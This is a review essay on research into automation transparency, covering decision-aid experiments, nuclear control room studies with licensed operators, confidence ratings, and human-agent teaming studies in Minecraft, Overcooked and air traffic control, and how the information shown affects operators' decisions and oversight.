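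The two columns need to be read together, because someone who accepted every plan would score 100 percent in one and zero in the other. That person would be right in five missions out of eight, or about 63 percent. Based on the rates in the table, participants were right about 68 percent of the time when they saw only the plan, which is barely better than accepting every plan. They were right about 80 percent of the time when they also saw reasons, and about 86 percent when they saw both reasons and uncertainty.

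Showing reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty helped almost entirely with the bad plans, and the 2-point gain on good plans could have been chance. Participants accepted 19 percent of bad plans, down from 33 percent, which would be valuable in a real operation. But each participant saw only three bad plans per screen, so each person accepted, on average, less than half a bad plan fewer per screen.

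The fuller screens did not increase workload or decision time, although Chen and colleagues had expected workload to rise. Presumably participants who saw only the plan still had to think about speed and coverage themselves, so the extra text replaced some of that work.

Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions more when the screen showed reasons and uncertainty than when it showed only the plan. The information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment could not show what happens when a machine's explanation contains the same mistake as its advice.

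Van de Merwe and colleagues report that people again made more correct decisions in a similar experiment, and that they took longer to respond to the agent's plans in one of the later experiments with several unmanned vehicles. A few extra seconds might be worthwhile if they help people avoid a bad plan, but the delay could also be harmful when defending a base. Among the experiments in which researchers timed people judging an agent's proposals, transparency slowed responses in one, sped them up in two, and made no difference in one.

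### Seventeen studies and a meta-analysis

The 2022 review also shows that the benefits depend on what the person has to do. In six studies, people responded to proposals, as they did with Mercado's planner. Transparency generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none of these studies found a change in workload. In another five, people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. Transparency mostly improved their performance too, although one of the nuclear experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson was an exception.

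In the remaining six studies, people only watched, and van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear pattern, partly because there was hardly any performance to measure. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which 45 students monitored a small robotic vehicle that travelled with soldiers. One group saw the vehicle's current status, another also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well.

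Boyce and colleagues found that trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasoning. They also measured situation awareness by asking questions during the task, and found no differences between the groups. They nevertheless concluded that such displays had the potential to improve soldiers' situation awareness, which their result doesn't support. But with only about 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) did find an effect with a similar robot. According to Bhaskara, people understood the robot's behaviour and predicted its future better when the display included projected outcomes, but adding uncertainty didn't help them further.

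In *Meta-analysis qualifying and quantifying the benefits of automation transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined study results statistically rather than only counting studies. They found that transparency improved accuracy, speed and situation awareness, and made people depend more on the automation. The size of the benefit is less clear from a later paper, *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In it, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg first describe the effect on accuracy as large and later as small to medium, although Wickens worked on both papers.

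Depending more on automation helps only when the automation is right. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others as finding that it did. Participants in that experiment became more inclined to agree with the aid, rejected less of its bad advice, and got worse at telling good advice from bad.

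Skraaning and colleagues, the strongest critics of SAT, wrote in 2020 that it was too early to consider the model either verified or validated.

Verification means checking whether the screens used in experiments represent the model. Skraaning and colleagues found that the screens differed even when they came from the laboratory that invented SAT, and that information belonging to one level sometimes appeared at another. As Bhaskara describes them, Mercado's planner showed uncertainty at the level above reasoning, while Selkowitz's robot display showed projected outcomes there and left uncertainty for a fourth step. "Level 3" results from two experiments can therefore refer to different information.

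Some variety is reasonable, since a planner for a fleet of vehicles and a robot walking with soldiers need different screens. But the more freedom designers have in interpreting the levels, the more each experiment tests one particular screen rather than the model.

Skraaning and colleagues thought the evidence for the predicted benefits was strongest in performance and trust, though still "fickle". Workload results matched expectations in only parts of the data, and effects on situation awareness were rare and small. The researchers also wanted experiments to include a baseline control condition.

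The criticisms weaken SAT as a theory more than they weaken the practical case for giving reasons. The three levels don't have to be correct for a designer to decide whether to add a short explanation to a planner. The experiments are much less helpful for deciding what to write when there is room for only one more line of text.

### Kind and amount

In all 17 studies, researchers started with a basic screen and added to it in steps, so each new kind of information also made the screen fuller. Statisticians call this confounding, because the kind and amount of information changed together and the results can't show which one made the difference.

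In Mercado's experiment, people rejected bad plans most often when they saw uncertainty, but they always saw the reasons along with it. The results therefore fit several explanations. A warning about fog may be all people need to catch a bad plan, in which case the designer could leave out the sprocket and most of the text. Or the warning may help only someone who already knows that the plan depends on speed. It's also possible that any relevant addition would have made people look longer and check more carefully.

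A good way to start separating them would be to test Chen and colleagues' idea of showing people in a hurry only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it.

Disappointing results are ambiguous in the same way. Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy and an agent advised them to change route. Participants accepted bad advice less often when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave only the recommendation. When the agent also said how old that information was, for example one hour, the improvement disappeared.

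Fog can clear in an hour, so it is hard to believe that people are better off not knowing the age of a report, as this result seems to suggest. Wright and colleagues thought the time created ambiguity because the agent did not indicate what to make of it. Bhaskara suggested that too much information might have made people complacent. A designer would explain the time more clearly if the first explanation is right, and remove it if the second is.

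A better experiment would use four screens: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, the plan with uncertainty, and the plan with both. This would show what each addition contributes and whether the two work better together. A fifth screen, with the same amount of text but nothing useful for the decision, would show whether clutter does harm. The extra screens would require more missions per participant or more participants, which may be why the step-by-step design is so popular.

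The step-by-step design is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether status is enough. Most of the studies compared something close to status alone with status plus reasons, and when people had to make a decision, they usually did better with the reasons included. It is unclear whether they benefited from understanding the machine or simply from having more help with the task.

### When the explanation contains the mistake

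In one of the larger experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) asked 131 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission. The students had to consider how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. These factors had different weights, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. An aid called the Recommender gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time.

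For half the missions, the students saw how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar charts showing how it calculated the scores.

With the fuller display, students accepted about 91 percent of the good advice, up from 86 percent. They also made correct decisions about a second faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the aid more. But they rejected only 73 percent of the bad advice, essentially unchanged from 72 percent. Overall, they distinguished good advice from bad somewhat better, but were also more inclined to agree with the aid.

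This differs from Mercado's result, where reasons also helped people reject bad plans. One likely explanation is that the mistakes had different sources. Mercado's planner displayed accurate information and went wrong because of things outside it. When the Recommender was wrong, its charts were wrong too. If it missed rain on a vehicle's route, the chart had no rain symbol, and nothing about the score looked unusual. To catch the error, a student had to suspect the chart might be wrong and take the time to compare it with the map.

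The bar charts also reduced the arithmetic the students had to do, which could explain much of the gain in speed even if the students understood the Recommender no better.

Before the students used the Recommender, they completed 20 practice missions without help and chose correctly about 83 percent of the time. Weighting the later results by how often the advice was right gives an overall accuracy of about 83 percent with the sparser display and 87 percent with the fuller one. With the sparser display, then, the aid made the students faster but no more accurate than they had been alone, and their accuracy improved only when the display gave the extra information. The comparison with practice probably overstates the aid's benefit, because the students were still learning during those missions.

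### Confidence ratings

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a much shorter addition to the display. For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a note that the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students had learned that "highly" meant 90 percent sure and "somewhat" meant 60 percent, and the ratings were accurate.

The confidence ratings brought no overall benefit. The students clearly noticed them, because they agreed with the aid more often when it was highly confident, but the ratings did not help them tell when they should agree. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted 91 percent of its good advice and rejected 64 percent of its bad advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87 percent of the good advice and rejected 74 percent of the bad.

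Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low rating would prompt students to study the charts more carefully, so that the two kinds of information would work together, but they found no sign of this. The worst case is wrong advice given with high confidence, and students failed to catch more than a third of those mistakes.

This is compatible with the 14-point gain from uncertainty in Mercado's experiment because the two messages are different, as Tatasciore and colleagues point out. A person who reads that fog might affect speed has something to check, while one who reads "somewhat confident" learns how likely a mistake is but not where it might be.

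In 2025, Pharmer and her co-authors also found no benefit from confidence ratings in a different task. They asked 56 students to steer a ship on a screen to avoid another ship, with advice from an aid called Caskade. Half of the students saw Caskade's confidence ratings. This half followed its turning advice 75 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratings did not make their manoeuvres safer or change their trust in the aid.

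These ratings were not very informative, however. They varied only between 65 and 80 percent, while the aid's real accuracy on turns ranged from 59 percent for the hardest problems to 100 percent for the easiest. Someone who saw the rating fall by ten points had little reason to suspect such a large drop in accuracy. The result is therefore weaker evidence against confidence ratings than that of the 2024 experiment, in which the ratings were accurate.

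### Explaining the rules beforehand

The same 2025 article includes an experiment in which the explanation came before the task, so it took up no space on the screen. In this task, the rules for avoiding collisions usually meant turning right to pass behind the other ship, but turning left was sometimes safer. In a 2020 study with an earlier version of Caskade, students followed only 48 percent of the advice to turn left.

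Pharmer and her co-authors then changed Caskade so that it factored in the rules along with safety and efficiency, and told 72 new students about this in the instructions. These students followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time. Presumably they found it easier to accept advice that broke the rules when they knew the aid had factored them in.

The results are hard to attribute to the explanation alone, because the researchers changed the aid at the same time and compared different groups of students. They also contradict themselves about whether the change made the ships safer, saying in the experiment's discussion that safety improved but in the general discussion that the distance between the ships was no greater than in 2020.

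People can also follow advice more often without using it well. In this experiment, students followed correct turning advice 72 percent of the time and wrong advice 68 percent of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. The 68 percent figure is rough because there were only four pieces of wrong advice. Still, it was an improvement on the earlier study, where students followed 85 percent of the wrong advice.

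Trust explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often the students followed Caskade, so a designer who asks users whether they trust a display learns rather little about whether they will follow it.

### Experienced navigators

In 12 of the 17 studies in the 2022 review, the participants were not experts in the task, and only four studies used people with relevant experience. The findings may therefore not apply to experts such as ship commanders, who might need fewer explanations because they can work out the reasons themselves, or might make better use of the explanations they get.

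Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, examines transparency in ships that steer themselves while a person supervises. To learn what navigators need to know, Van de Merwe and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 of them, then developed a display in workshops with five. They arranged the information in layers, each revealing more of the system's reasoning. Based on their earlier review, such a display might show the objects the system has detected, how it classifies them, which ones pose a risk of collision, and which routes it rates best.

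In a study published in 2024, they tested the display with 34 navigators. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. Tatasciore and colleagues include the experiment among studies of experts that generally support transparency. They also cite it in warning designers to be careful about transparency in tasks where time is short, such as navigation.

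That warning comes from researchers whose own participants decided faster with more information, but those participants, who were students, had a different task from a navigator's. The students could compare two finished scores on a bar chart almost at once, whereas a navigator has to read the system's account of the traffic and check it against the actual traffic. The students also knew when to check, because every mission ended with a recommendation to accept or reject. Someone supervising a ship that steers itself may get no such prompt, and has to notice that a decision needs questioning before an explanation can help.

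## Nuclear control rooms: three experiments with licensed operators

An operator in a nuclear control room, like the supervisor of a self-steering ship, often has to notice a problem without any prompt. Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in three experiments with licensed crews. The crews worked in full-scope simulators, which imitate a whole plant rather than a single task.

The experiments covered two very different kinds of automation. One kind acts on individual components, such as a pump or a valve, and the other runs the plant as a whole. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five sorts of component automation:

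- Interlocks block actions in situations where safety is critical.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within set operating values.
- Protections keep it within set safety values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Each of these follows a fairly simple rule, but its effects can be puzzling if the operator can't see the rule being applied. Suppose an operator orders a valve to open and it stays shut. The valve may have jammed, or an interlock may be holding it shut because opening it would be dangerous. A display that shows only the valve's position looks the same in both cases, and an operator who wrongly assumes the valve has jammed might try to bypass the interlock.

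### Automation shown beside the equipment

The first two experiments made component automation visible. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the researchers showed automatic activity next to the components on the plant displays, added dedicated displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave operators spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. The operators ran the plant themselves and dealt with upsets as they occurred.

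With this extra information, operators responded faster to minor and major upsets. They also detected more process deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They rated the work as less complex, even though they had more to look at and listen to. This was probably because they no longer had to deduce what the automation was doing from its effects on the plant.

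An older paper makes the evidence from the first experiment look less solid. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, report two experiments so similar to these that they are probably the same ones. Licensed operators handled two types of automation malfunction, using either an interface that gave explicit graphical and verbal feedback about the automation or one that left them to infer its activity. The choice of interface had a clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together only in the second experiment, but the results of the first pointed to specific changes that the interface needed.

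Skraaning and Jamieson, by contrast, say both experiments appear to support transparency. Both accounts could be right, since operators can respond faster without clearly improving the overall result. But if both accounts describe the same experiments, the first attempt at a transparent interface only partly succeeded.

### What failed and why

The first two experiments differed most clearly in their results for situation awareness. In the first, operators received "behavioural" feedback, which identified the equipment that had failed but not the cause, and they reported no better situation awareness than with a traditional interface. In the second, situation awareness improved only when the spoken feedback was also "diagnostic", meaning that it gave the cause.

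A behavioural message might be "pump 2 has stopped", which gives only the pump's status. A diagnostic message might add "because its oil pressure was low". The operator then knows to look at the oil pressure first, because restarting the pump won't help while the pressure is still low.

Of all the experiments on transparency, this comparison bears most directly on whether showing a system's status is enough. In the studies of decision aids, reasons usually came with charts, symbols or blocks of text, some of which also did part of the person's work. In the nuclear comparison, both kinds of message were spoken, both concerned a failure, and they could differ by as little as one clause.

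Even licensed operators reported understanding the situation better when they heard the cause, and they are about as close as an experiment is likely to get to experts who can recall the reasons themselves.

An important limitation is that the operators rated their own awareness, using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. An explanation could easily make operators feel better informed without improving what they know. The faster responses and better detection are some reassurance, but these also appeared in the first experiment, where operators didn't hear the cause.

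The review also doesn't make clear whether the second experiment included operators who heard only behavioural feedback, or whether the comparison is with such operators in the first experiment. If they were in the first, the improvement might have come from other changes to the interface. A comparison within the second experiment would be much stronger, although the diagnostic messages would still have contained more information as well as a different kind.

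These messages gave the causes of equipment failures, whereas the reasons in a decision aid explain why a machine chose one plan over another. The result is therefore good evidence for telling operators the cause of a fault, but weaker evidence for showing them how an agent makes decisions. An incorrect diagnosis may also leave operators worse off than if they had heard only the status.

### An agent that ran the plant

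The third experiment took place in 2009 at HAMMLAB, a laboratory in Halden, Norway, where crews run a simulated plant from a control room while researchers watch from a gallery. This time the automation was an agent in charge of the whole plant. Its task was to carry out the start-up procedure, taking the reactor from cold to 50 percent power, and it also did some basic monitoring for deviations. The operators watched the agent and helped when something failed.

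Jamieson explained the design at a Norwegian human factors meeting, and Johnsen (2011) reproduces the slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*. When the agent ran into a problem, it paused and kept the plant in its current state. In one example, it paused because of a problem with the seal steam, which keeps air from leaking into the turbine around its shaft. The operators had to solve the problem and press "Continue" before the start-up could resume.

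Together, two additional displays showed operators what the agent had done, what it was doing and what it would do next. One used a series of circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, with details of the current action and any alarms. The other gave an overview of the start-up, with each sector representing part of the procedure. Crews without these displays had to work out the state of the plant from its temperatures, pressures and other readings, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

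The displays brought no clear benefit. Van de Merwe and colleagues report no difference in situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or the operators' ratings of their own performance. Operators with the displays detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

According to Jamieson's slides, operators still generally appreciated the displays, which gave them a good overview and helped them predict what was coming. The displays also increased their trust in the automation. But operators complained that the strategy for what to do when the agent paused was unclear, and they wanted more control. A list of completed steps is of limited use to an operator who has just been handed back a half-started reactor and needs to know what to do about the seal steam.

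Jamieson and van de Merwe and colleagues describe the displays as mostly covering the agent's activities and plans, with little about its reasons. The disappointing result is therefore evidence against showing operators a fuller account of what an agent is doing, but much weaker evidence on whether explaining its reasons would have helped them.

### Why the displays may have failed

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency seems to work for components, but that designers should be careful about assuming it also works for agents. This is reasonable advice, but the experiments can't show that the agent made the difference, because so much else changed along with it.

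| | Component experiments | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Many devices, each with a narrow job | One agent carrying out the start-up |
| Operators' role | Run the plant and respond to upsets | Watch the agent and help when it stops |
| Where the information appeared | Beside the equipment, on dedicated displays and by voice | On separate displays |
| Measure of situation awareness | Operators' ratings of their own awareness | A different test, the Process Overview Measure |

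A comparison within the agent experiment is easier to interpret. The agent ran the plant whether or not the crew had the extra displays, so its presence alone can't explain why crews with the displays detected less. Unless the result was due to chance, adding the displays made detection worse. We can't tell from the experiment whether the cause was what the displays showed, how much they showed or where they were.

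Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may not have had the capacity to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays grabbed their attention. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues went further, citing the experiment as demonstrating that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, since the operators reported no increase in workload. But an operator who stops checking the plant to read about the agent may not feel any busier, so the workload ratings don't prove that the operators had attention to spare. A record of where they looked would be a better test.

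The position of the information could matter for the same reason. In the component experiments, an operator who looked at a valve could see beside it what the automation was doing to that valve. In the agent experiment, operators had to look away from the plant to follow the automation. Jamieson's slides list the choice between integrated and separate displays among the design decisions. But the component experiments also included some dedicated displays, and operators did well with those. A separate display may do little harm if operators turn to it when they have a question about one controller, and more harm if it is the most active display in the room throughout a start-up.

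The increase in trust suggests another explanation. A crew that watches an agent work through its list without difficulty may decide the agent needs less checking. That can be reasonable, particularly when the agent does some of the monitoring itself, but it is a mistake if a deviation lies outside what the agent monitors. Moving the agent's information onto the ordinary plant displays would help operators who were looking in the wrong place, but it might not help those who had decided they didn't need to look.

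Jamieson and Skraaning noted in 2018 that the operators were also unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled the whole plant. New displays about a new machine are bound to attract attention, and some of that attention might fade after a few months at work.

The 2018 slides describe a search, in the same experiment, for signs that the agent had made crews lose track of what the plant was doing. The researchers looked for unusually poor awareness and performance, had a process expert press a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track, and went through logs, videos and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators appeared to be following events. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected from so much automation had not occurred. Any harm from the displays was therefore probably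 narrower than a general loss of awareness. The missed deviations also had no measurable effect on whether crews achieved their goals, though they might matter more in a real plant than in the scenarios.

Small samples are common in this kind of research because licensed operators are hard to recruit. Besides transparency, the 2009 experiment also varied the overview displays, the difficulty of the scenarios and the staffing arrangements for control rooms with more than one unit. This variation could easily hide a modest benefit. It is a less convincing explanation for the harm, which appeared in both detection and checking, although researchers who measure many outcomes will sometimes get a bad result by chance.

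To narrow this down, researchers could put the agent's information on the ordinary plant displays and see whether detection recovers. They could also move the component information to a separate screen and see whether its benefits disappear. If both happened, the position of the information would be the main problem, and the kind of automation would matter much less than Skraaning and Jamieson's conclusion suggests.

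### Full, attainable and minimal comprehension

In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues asked how well operators in future plants should be expected to understand automation. They distinguished three degrees:

- **Full comprehension** is a deep understanding of how the automation works inside.
- **Attainable comprehension** is what their translucent box would provide, a simplified rationale for trusting the automation's decisions.
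- **Minimal comprehension** is the seeing-through approach, in which the automation seems invisible.

Full comprehension is a realistic aim for an interlock, whose rule might fit in a sentence, but it is harder to achieve for the learning systems that the researchers expected to reach nuclear plants as smarter alarms, diagnosis tools and decision aids. They thought the industry faced an awkward choice because the most capable systems tended to be the hardest to understand, and a plant that rejected them might struggle to compete with other sources of power. They proposed attainable comprehension as a compromise, and suggested looking for design ideas in how people work with a butler, a horse or a hunting dog. A rider can know that a horse shies at water, and plan for it, without knowing much about how the horse thinks.

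These categories are useful for deciding what operators should learn, but they don't determine what to put on a screen. The 2009 agent followed a start-up procedure, which a trained operator could understand very well. Its displays still didn't help, and the results suggest that the operators' attention was a bigger problem than their comprehension.

Attainable comprehension's emphasis on trust also deserves some suspicion, because the agent's displays built trust and operators with these displays checked the plant less. A simplified rationale would have to show operators when to doubt the automation as well as when to rely on it.

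### What regulators ask for

Regulators review nuclear control rooms, so designers can't settle these questions on their own. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) sets out principles for the reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under these principles, displays should keep operators aware not only of the automation's status but also of its goals, progress, difficulties, responsibilities and processes, including the basis of its reasoning.

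Some of their principles fit the Halden results well. Displays should help operators tell whether a failure is in the automation or in the equipment connected to it, which is similar to the diagnostic feedback that worked in the second experiment. Displays should also show how the automation interacts with the plant's systems and components, which is easier when both are on the same screen. The automation's messages should be graded by importance so that they don't intrude too much. The principles generally call for more than minimal comprehension of automation that people supervise, since operators are supposed to understand its abilities, limits and goals and be able to predict what it will do.

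In July 2020 the NRC issued the third revision of NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control room displays. The NRC has also examined whether these guidelines and a related document are adequate for adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. It judged them sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor such systems and detect their failures, but not for reviewing features specific to adaptive automation, such as the conditions that trigger a change.

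That gap may become more important. Designers of advanced reactors are considering more automation for economic reasons as those reactors near deployment, according to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025). In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (*Safety Science*, April 2025), Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues reviewed 14 empirical papers and found that researchers' ideas were shifting from displays that always show a great deal towards adaptive transparency, in which the amount of information changes to suit the operator and the situation.

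The 2009 experiment makes this idea attractive. An agent's display could stay sparse while a start-up goes smoothly, leaving operators free to watch the plant, and then give a full explanation when the agent pauses. But a deviation that the agent failed to detect wouldn't trigger the explanation, so the display would stay sparse just when the crew most needed to look more closely. Operators would also have to know why the display was sparse, because an empty space could mean either that all is well or that the software has wrongly left out information they need.

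## Learned agents that report what they are doing

An operator who knows a machine's rules can work out a lot from a short status message, but a system that has learned its behaviour from data or by trial and error may have no rules for the operator to recall.

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, listed this among the new problems that learning brings, along with the pace of change. Developers may update such systems every month, week or even day, so operators "can't just train once and be done". The two problems are separate, because an operator might still learn how a system behaves by watching it if nobody updates it. Frequent updates make that knowledge out of date.

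Agents built on language models are even harder to predict. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent works out its path as it goes and revises it as results come in. It may also behave differently next time because someone has changed the model, its instructions or its tools. A pilot who sees "altitude hold" knows roughly what the next ten minutes will look like, but a programmer who sees "reading files" can predict much less, since the agent might next edit a file, pass the job to another agent or stop.

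In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) advise designers that people who know a task well can infer what an agent intends from its visible state, while people who don't will need its reasons or its plans. The advice is plausible, but it assumes that people who know the task also understand the agent, and an experienced driver can still be baffled by a self-driving car. The experimental evidence also fits only half of the advice.

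### A short phrase or the whole decision tree

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared a status report directly with a display of how the agent made its decisions. They seem to have been the first to do this with an agent that worked alongside the person. They designed the agent's decision trees by hand, without any learning, as stand-ins for the readable models that some learning methods produce.

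The task was to build an 89-piece house in Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build with them. The agent could fetch materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. One decision tree predicted what the person was doing, and a second used that prediction to choose the agent's next action. Each tree had only four possible outcomes.

The screen had three versions. One gave no explanation, one gave the trees' current outcomes as short phrases, and one showed the complete trees with the active branches highlighted. All three included a live view from the agent's position, so even people who got no explanation could see much of what the agent was doing.

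In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes they answered questions about what was happening, how the agent made its decisions and what it would do next. The displays made no difference to answers about what was happening, presumably because the live view already showed this. Both the phrases and the trees helped people understand the agent's decisions, but only the trees clearly helped them predict its behaviour compared with no explanation.

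In the second study, 30 people had to build the house with the agent while Paleja and colleagues timed them. Each person first built it alone, and these times fell into two clusters, which the researchers called 17 experts and 13 novices. (Even the novices had played for at least 20 hours.)

The novices finished sooner with the short phrases than with either the trees or no explanation, and the trees gave them no benefit. The experts took longer with an explanation than without one, and longer still if the display included the agent's guess about what the expert was doing as well as its own choice of action.

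The experts needed the least information, as Li and colleagues would expect, but the novices did best with a phrase rather than a full account. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the experts lost time reading about an agent that was already doing roughly what they expected.

This is some of the best evidence for plain status reports, but the experiment favoured them. The researchers had tuned the agent to be helpful, and they measured success only by speed. Nobody had to catch the agent making a serious mistake, which is when knowing its reasons should help most. The groups were also small. However, a tree with four outcomes is far simpler than most learned policies, so a full display of a typical policy would probably take even longer to read.

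People still rated the agent with trees as more intelligent and a better partner than the agent with no explanation. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so a designer who went by the experts' preferences might well have picked a screen that slowed them down.

### Announcing the next onion

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried status reports with an agent that had learned its behaviour. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions into pots and serve the soup.

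The agent's "manager" chose one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and its "worker" made the moves to carry it out. Fernandes and Sardinha turned the manager's current choice into a sentence for the human player. The sentence was accurate in a way that many explanations aren't, because it named the choice that controlled the agent's movements.

In a pilot with eight students, a running account of every choice was overwhelming. The researchers then limited the announcements to certain moments, such as when the player was in the agent's way or the agent switched subtasks, and allowed at most one every six seconds.

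In the main experiment, 14 people played with a silent agent, 14 played with an agent that announced its actions as text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 played with an agent that announced them in a synthetic voice. Each person played four 80-second games.

| | Silent | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

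The differences in score and in improvement could both be due to chance. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so it doesn't show that the announcements were useless. Most of the players were keen gamers, who may have had little need for the announcements.

Fernandes and Sardinha see the faster improvement as a hint that announcements help people adapt to an agent. But the players with announcements may just have been catching up after a worse start. If each group improved at a steady rate, these players were about 18 points behind the others in the first game and 4 points behind in the last.

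The one clear result was that speech weakened the players' sense of partnership with the agent. Text had no reliable effect on it.

The likely reason is that the manager has no plan and chooses a subtask again at every step of the game, based on what it observes at that moment. "Getting an onion" is true when the player hears it, but an instant later the manager may choose to fetch a dish instead. When a human cook calls out that they are getting an onion, they are also making a small promise, so the other cook leaves the onions to them. The agent's announcement sounded the same but didn't commit the agent to getting the onion.

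The wording probably added to the problem, because the sentences began with phrases like "I'm going to" and "Now I'll", which are about the future, while the manager's choice concerned only the present.

One player who read the text complained that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A" and then did something else. Other players who were shown text didn't notice the messages until late in the session. Speech is much harder to miss, which could explain why only the people who heard the agent felt let down.

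Fernandes and Sardinha offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but the voice itself may also have mattered. It came from each player's own web browser, so some people may have disliked how it sounded rather than the agent's changes of plan. A good test would keep the voice and the sentences the same but make the agent finish whatever it announced.

They also suggest building agents that commit to a subtask for longer than a single step. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, call for something similar for agents in general, with software that tracks an agent's outstanding commitments as well as the state of its work. The drawback is that a committed agent might still fetch an onion after its partner has just fetched one. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to do what it has announced unless the situation changes,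 and then to announce that it has changed its plan.

### What air traffic controllers looked for

Experts can use their knowledge of the job to make up for some of what they don't know about an agent. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. The agents issued clearances, which are instructions for an aircraft to change its height or heading.

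One agent, Hawk, followed rules and decided only on the next clearance. The other, Falcon, calculated efficient plans for many aircraft together. Neither was a learned system. For both agents, the screen listed recent clearances and marked the "relevant" aircraft, those that limited what a selected aircraft could safely do. For Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

The controllers judged Hawk by its clearances and the aircraft it treated as relevant. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one might catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the speeds differed by only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. From the clearances alone, they could have seen that Hawk was controlling the traffic oddly, but they would have had to guess why.

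In another case, the controllers did have to guess why Hawk acted as it did. It kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have left to navigate for itself. The controllers could see from their knowledge of the job that these instructions were poor, but they knew too little about Hawk to explain why it gave them.

With Falcon, the controllers could check the plans as well as the relevant aircraft. They liked having complete plans, but one said there was "a lot to interpret", and they generally found Hawk easier to follow. Falcon is more complicated than Hawk and also displays more, so either difference could have caused the difficulty.

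Seeing how the agents made decisions didn't necessarily make the controllers trust them. They trusted an agent when it controlled traffic to their own professional standards, and their confidence fell when it repeated a mistake.

Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They didn't report how many controllers took part or include a comparison without the extra information. The sessions are useful for learning what controllers look for but can't establish that the displays lead to better decisions.

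A controller could judge a learned agent's clearances against the same professional standards, but marking the relevant aircraft might be harder. Falcon identifies them as it plans, whereas a neural network might not contain a list of them. Designers could calculate one separately, but the display might then highlight aircraft that had nothing to do with the network's decision.

### Before, during or after

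Researchers who agree that learned systems are hard to predict still disagree about when operators should get information about them. Endsley wants more of it displayed in real time. If an operator's knowledge of the system is always going out of date, the display has to supply what the operator is missing, including what information the system lacks about the situation and whether it can handle what is coming.

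Miller, whose view the National Academies committee contrasted with this one, would give operators the information before or after the task, when they are less busy. A plan agreed in advance can make a short status message more informative. For example, if a supervisor knows that a drone will fly to a valley, search it for an hour and then come home, they need only the word "searching" and a clock to know why the drone is there and when it will leave. But this works only if the drone follows the plan. Nobody could have briefed the Overcooked players on their partner's plans, because the partner had none. A briefing can also go out of date if the developer updates the system before the mission, and a review after the task comes too late to help with the decision that prompted it.

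Endsley's position has the opposite weakness, because reading a display takes attention. Both the Minecraft experts and the nuclear operators who supervised an agent did worse in some respects when they had more to look at.

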